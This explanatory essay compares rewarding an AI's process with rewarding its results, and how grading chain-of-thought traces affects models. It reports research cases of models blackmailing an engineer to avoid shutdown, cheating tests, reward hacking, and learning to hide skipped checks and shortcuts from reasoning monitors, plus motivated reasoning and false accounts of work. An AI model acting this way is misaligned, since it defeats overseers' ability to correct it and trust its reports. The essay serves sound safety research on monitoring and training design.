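In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found something like the opposite effect. They used fictional dilemmas in which a Claude model could misbehave, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them on average.

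| Training examples | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well and explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| The same kind of examples with reasons, in a larger set (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to users facing dilemmas of their own (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

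The AI behaved well in both of the first two sets of examples, so the drop from 15% to 3% came from how it explained itself. The advice was even more efficient and generalised better to a broader automated audit. Without the stage in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), misbehaviour was 19%.

The two experiments used nearly the same method. Researchers added an instruction that changed how a model reasoned, kept only the examples in which it behaved well, and removed the instruction before training on them. An instruction to pass tests at any cost led to more cheating after training, while instructions to care about honesty and rules led to less misbehaviour. In both cases, the reasoning in the examples affected the trained model's behaviour in a way that the actions alone can't explain.

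Neither experiment shows that raters should reward good reasons. Both trained models to imitate chosen examples rather than rewarding them for convincing a judge. Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF, which worked even worse than selecting for good behaviour. They think that model was a poor judge of how an AI should act in such dilemmas. Shah and colleagues warn that penalising suspicious reasoning may teach an AI to hide it. A safer lesson is to choose carefully which reasoning goes into the training examples.

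It is also unclear how far the benefits extend. The "reasoning" in Kutasov and colleagues' examples was an explanation written for the user, with the model's private reasoning trace switched off, and the tests used fictional scenarios. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

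These views are compatible, because teaching reasons can generalise better than teaching examples and still not generalise well enough. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of the broader audit. Anthropic also named "motivated reasoning" as one of two alignment problems behind the security incidents, and a model that has learned to give good reasons may be able to give them for whatever it was going to do anyway.

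### People who answer for their methods or their results

Psychologists have similarly studied whether people make better judgments when they expect to justify their methods or to be judged on their results. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* that people who had to answer for their procedure made better-calibrated predictions, meaning that their stated probabilities better matched how often things happened.

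Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and method but whose views they don't know. When people know the audience's views, they tend to move towards them. Training on ratings leaves an AI little uncertainty about its raters' views, since it shows the AI what they like thousands of times. A developer could restore some of that uncertainty by changing raters and varying which steps they inspect.

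Later studies found that process accountability does not always have an advantage. In *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) had people predict outcomes from several clues. Being accountable for the process helped when the clues' effects could simply be added together. It gave no advantage when the meaning of one clue depended on another, probably because people find that kind of judgment hard to reduce to explicit rules. Raters may have the same trouble with an agent whose skill lies in recognising complicated patterns.

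In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017, *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*) randomly assigned forecasters to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. Those who answered for accuracy forecast better than those who answered for reasoning, and the gap grew over time, but the reasoning group was better at sharing knowledge that helped others.

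Outcome accountability suits forecasting unusually well. Forecasters got many results, a precise rule scored them, and nobody could improve a score by tampering with world events. Forecasters could also discover methods unknown to the people judging their reasoning. A developer has none of these advantages when judging an agent that deletes one important folder.

### Choosing what to reward

Process supervision is easiest to justify when results are rare, late or open to tampering, the AI can't edit the record of its steps, and raters can recognise a bad step. The reward should then depend on what the record shows. If early steps can affect how later ones are measured, the reward should also depend on how the overseer expects each step to turn out, not on later scores. The table applies this to some typical jobs.

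| Job | What to reward | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem that a computer can check | The result | An error in the statement to be proved |
| Forecasting many short-term events | The result, averaged over many forecasts | Too few forecasts to average out luck |
| Deleting files, with a complete log | The actions in the log | Needless checks that earn credit |
| Writing tests and then a program | Each step, by an overseer's foresight | A single step that fools the overseer |
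| Any job where the agent's message is the only record | The result, if anyone can observe it in time | Rewarding false accounts until the result is known |

A developer who rewards the process should still collect results and use them to test the raters. If runs with high process scores lose files as often as runs with low ones, the raters are probably rewarding the wrong steps. With losses as rare as Agent A's, this test would take hundreds of runs.

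## What happens when the stated reasoning itself is graded

Developers may reward an AI's process in any of three ways. They may grade its actions one at a time, for example by checking whether Agent A opened the backup before deleting the folder. They may grade whether its written reasoning is correct, as people did with steps in math solutions. Or they may grade the intentions its reasoning expresses, marking a trace down for "I'll skip the check" or up for "I don't want the user to lose anything".

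The case for process supervision is that it rewards good actions and correct steps. Grading expressed intentions is riskier, because a model can change what it writes without changing what it does. Most of the evidence comes from automated graders scoring real AI reasoning during training. It shows how such scores affect a model, but not how human raters would score the reasoning.

### When the text and the task pull apart

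*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) makes its predictions by splitting the reward into a part that depends only on the final output and a part that depends only on the trace. The two parts are *in conflict* if a trace that scores well can't describe the work that earns a good result. Suppose a model can pass a set of software tests only by cheating, and a monitor penalises any mention of cheating. The model then gets the most reward by cheating and writing about something else.

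The parts are *orthogonal* if a trace can score well and still describe the work accurately. For example, a model rewarded for writing in capital letters can still write that it is going to cheat. The parts are *aligned* if writing a high-scoring trace makes the model do work that improves the result. Rewards for sound reasoning steps should have this effect.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on two tasks: tracking a series of coin flips and planting a hidden weakness in a program. Once a model had been trained with conflicting rewards, a reader could no longer tell from its traces what it was doing, but still could after training with the other two kinds of reward. Models were also harder to train with conflicting rewards, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no hiding. The framework assumes that traces start out informative and that the model does important reasoning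 in them. Both assumptions may hold less well as models get better at solving problems without writing anything down.

A penalty for writing "I'll skip the check" conflicts with the task reward if skipping the check earns more. A bonus for expressing concern is probably orthogonal to the task reward, since a model can write that it cares about the files and then that it won't bother with the backup. The reasoning trace stays readable, but the bonus doesn't reward the model for checking.

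### Why a little grading can help

Suppose users approve every finished deletion because nobody has discovered a loss yet, and skipping the check raises the reward by 0.1. The developer subtracts 0.3 whenever a trace mentions skipping it. Before training, the model checks in 55% of runs, skips openly in 40% and skips silently in 5%. The table uses the same formula as the earlier example about false claims, and the same settings for light and heavy training.

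| | Before training | Light, traces not graded | Light, traces graded | Heavy, traces not graded | Heavy, traces graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the backup | 55% | 14% | 59% | 1% | 7% |
| Skips, and the trace mentions it | 40% | 76% | 1% | 88% | Under 1% |
| Skips, and the trace doesn't mention it | 5% | 10% | 40% | 11% | 93% |

Grading the traces helps a lot when training is light, but after heavy training the model skips the check almost as often as it would have without the grading, and its traces no longer mention skipping it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reported a similar pattern in March 2025. A little training against a monitor of the reasoning improved agents, but such training could also teach them to hide what they were doing.

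According to *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026), breaking a rule increases expected reward when the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. In the paper's example, the model initially admits 40 of every 45 skipped checks, so skipping loses 0.27 in reward on average and gains only 0.1. But training also favours silence about skipped checks, and once the model admits fewer than a third of them, skipping increases expected reward again.

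These figures are invented and are based on the assumption that the model can skip the check just as easily without writing about it. That is plausible when the model only has to leave out a step. A complicated fraud might require the model to plan in its written reasoning, which would make the fraud harder to hide.

### Google's accidental penalty

On October 13, 2026, Google reported that it had accidentally applied a penalty for *reward hacking* to a model's written reasoning during a training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

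Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

| Change from the start to the end of training | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Down 61% | How often hacking-related terms appeared, relative to the start |
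| From 11.2% to 36.4% | The share of all shortcuts that the model took silently |
| Up 26% | Features of solutions associated with shortcuts, relative to the start |

The first figure shows a 61% fall in the use of certain words, not in the number of shortcuts the model openly discussed. The second is a share of shortcuts rather than of all tasks, and neither figure gives the total number of shortcuts. The next table shows what the silent share would imply under different assumptions, for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training.

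| Assumption | All shortcuts | Mentioned | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 100 | 88.8 | 11.2 |
| End, if the total didn't change | 100 | 63.6 | 36.4 |
| End, if the total rose 26%, like the associated features | 126 | 80.1 | 45.9 |
| End, if mentioned shortcuts fell 61%, like the terms | 54.5 | 34.6 | 19.8 |

Silent shortcuts increase in every case. Their number could have stayed the same only if the total number of shortcuts had fallen by 69%. Both that fall and the last row of the table are hard to reconcile with the rise in associated features. The model probably mentioned fewer shortcuts and wrote less about each one. The total may well have risen, but the 26% isn't a count of shortcuts, because honest solutions can share some of those features.

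In a comparable run after Google stopped showing the traces to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty had suppressed these mentions. The comparison doesn't show whether the penalty made shortcuts themselves more or less common. The effect could also be larger or smaller in other companies' models. Cheng reports that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their traces, which could make it easier for them to hide hacking.

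### What developers intend and what happens

Google gave this run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI made a similar proposal in 2025, to train only with monitors that see a model's output and not its reasoning.

Some developers used to be more enthusiastic about rewarding reasoning. A LessWrong post on *Chain of Thought Monitorability* quotes an older Anthropic statement describing process-oriented learning as perhaps "the most promising path" to safe and transparent AI. The phrase "process-oriented learning" can cover practices with quite different risks, and Anthropic was not proposing to grade motives.

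Keeping traces out of the reward has also proved difficult. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes several accidents in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Anthropic exposed the traces of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed far fewer of Opus 4.6's traces, near the end of its training. Anthropic also exposed the traces of the earlier Opus 4, apparently because it hadn't decided whether to avoid this. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on readable traces, so protecting them was not a top priority.

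OpenAI later found that graders had seen reasoning traces during part of the training of several released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of runs. But a grader that can see a trace may largely ignore it. OpenAI found no easily measured effect of the traces on the graders' scores, and its measure of how well a monitor could read the models' traces stayed fairly constant.

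Redwood reviewed this evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and mostly agreed with OpenAI. The reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about releasing the models. The remaining concern is about effects too rare to show up in averages. For example, if 0.1% of the affected traces mentioned a desire for power and graders marked down only those, that would be 15 runs in a million, but the training was so large that it might still teach the model to stop mentioning such things. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed signs of misaligned goals at perhaps 3%.

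Simple audits can catch the larger accidents. If 8% of episodes expose the trace, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one. If only 0.01% do, the chance is about 1%. To detect exposure that rare, Redwood suggests changing a trace, leaving the rest of the run alone, and checking whether the score changes.

### The case for grading some reasoning

Leaving reasoning traces ungraded also has risks. Korbak and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that training on outcomes alone may stop encouraging readable reasoning if developers do much more of it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* examined the more hopeful result that traces become more informative early in such training, and found that this depends strongly on the training data. Developers who want readable traces may therefore have to reward them.

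Rewarding readability should be fairly safe as long as a readable trace can still describe the real work. But style rules can also cause conflicts. In the coin-flip task, a length penalty forced the model to use abbreviations, and a reader could no longer tell what it was tracking.

A better target may be how much a trace reveals. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) bases a reward on *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action $A$ and a trace $T$, it is

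$$I(A;T) = H(A) - H(A \mid T)$$

Here $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the action before reading the trace, and $H(A \mid T)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. In the backup example, $A$ is whether the agent checked, and $T$ is whether its trace mentions skipping the check. The trace provides about 0.74 bits of information about the action before training and about 0.01 bits after light training with graded traces. A reward for mutual information would therefore counteract the agent's tendency to leave skipped checks out of its trace.

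In the paper's experiments, this kind of training made monitors significantly more accurate without teaching models to hide their reasoning, and it also prevented reward hacking. In general, a reasoning trace can be informative about bad conduct, as when a model writes "I'm skipping the check."

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) also trains models with rewards based on both a monitor that reads their reasoning and a check of the result. It evaluates them with three other monitors, a sensible precaution because a model might learn only to score well with the monitor used in training.

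Hiding the trace from the grader doesn't fully protect it either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that rewarding only safe-looking outputs can also make traces look safe. The model may apply what it learned about its outputs to its reasoning. And because a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking output more likely, training reinforces both. Baum similarly argues that training can favour motivated reasoning even when nobody grades the reasoning. If concluding that the backup is probably fine leads to a quicker deletion and more reward, the model may come to conclude that more often. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies rewards that measure the wrong thing as another cause of traces becoming harder to monitor.

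Raters who approve of well-meaning closing messages could therefore make the reasoning traces sound well-meaning too, even if they never grade the traces. Redwood thinks this spillover could matter more than the small accident at OpenAI, and that focusing too heavily on preventing direct grading would be a mistake.

### Rewarding an honest report separately

OpenAI's December 2025 work on "confessions" is meant to encourage models to be honest about misconduct. Training rewards a truthful report of misconduct separately from the task, so admitting a shortcut doesn't lower the reward for the task.

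In the disk example, Agent C earns 0.9 for deleting the folder and falsely claiming to have checked the backup. If an admission cancelled that reward, Agent C would do better to keep up the lie. Under separate rewards, it keeps the 0.9 and can earn a further amount $h$ for an honest report. If a judge accepts true admissions with probability $t$ and false denials with probability $f$, admitting the lie earns more when

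$$0.9 + th > 0.9 + fh, \quad \text{or} \quad t > f$$

A judge with the log should meet this condition easily. A judge without the log may also meet it, because an agent has little reason to invent a fault. But a judge can reliably grade only the parts of a report that someone can check, which excludes motives.

This arrangement does not by itself stop the false claim, which still earns 0.9, but it helps the developer see where to look. Penalising whatever the agent admits would discourage admissions again. Even repairing the tasks where agents admit to cheating might create some pressure against admissions. Korbak and colleagues warn that reading traces to find and fix such tasks could, over several training runs, favour models whose reasoning reveals less.

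### What raters should read and what they should score

People who investigate an AI's behaviour should still be able to see its reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning did better in practical settings than those that saw only its actions, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says the advantage could be large. If a trace includes "the backup is probably fine", a rater knows to look in the log for a missing check.

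The score should then depend on the log. A rater who finds no backup check there deducts the same amount whether the reasoning trace expressed concern for the user's files, indifference to them, or neither. The agent gets no credit for stating concern, but if concern led it to check the backup, the log will show the check and the agent will get credit for that.

Even this rule leaves some pressure to keep admissions out of the trace. Suppose raters take off one point when they notice a missing check, and they notice it 90% of the time when the trace mentions it but only half the time when it doesn't. An admission then lowers the agent's score by 0.4 points on average, although the log supports every deduction.

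Developers could avoid this by dividing the work. One group would read traces from runs that don't count towards training, and turn what they find into a list of faults to look for in logs. A second group would score the training runs using that list and the logs, without seeing the traces. Where raters need to see both, developers could use Redwood's test and give different raters the same log with different traces. If the considerate trace gets a higher average score, raters are still rewarding the agent's stated motives.
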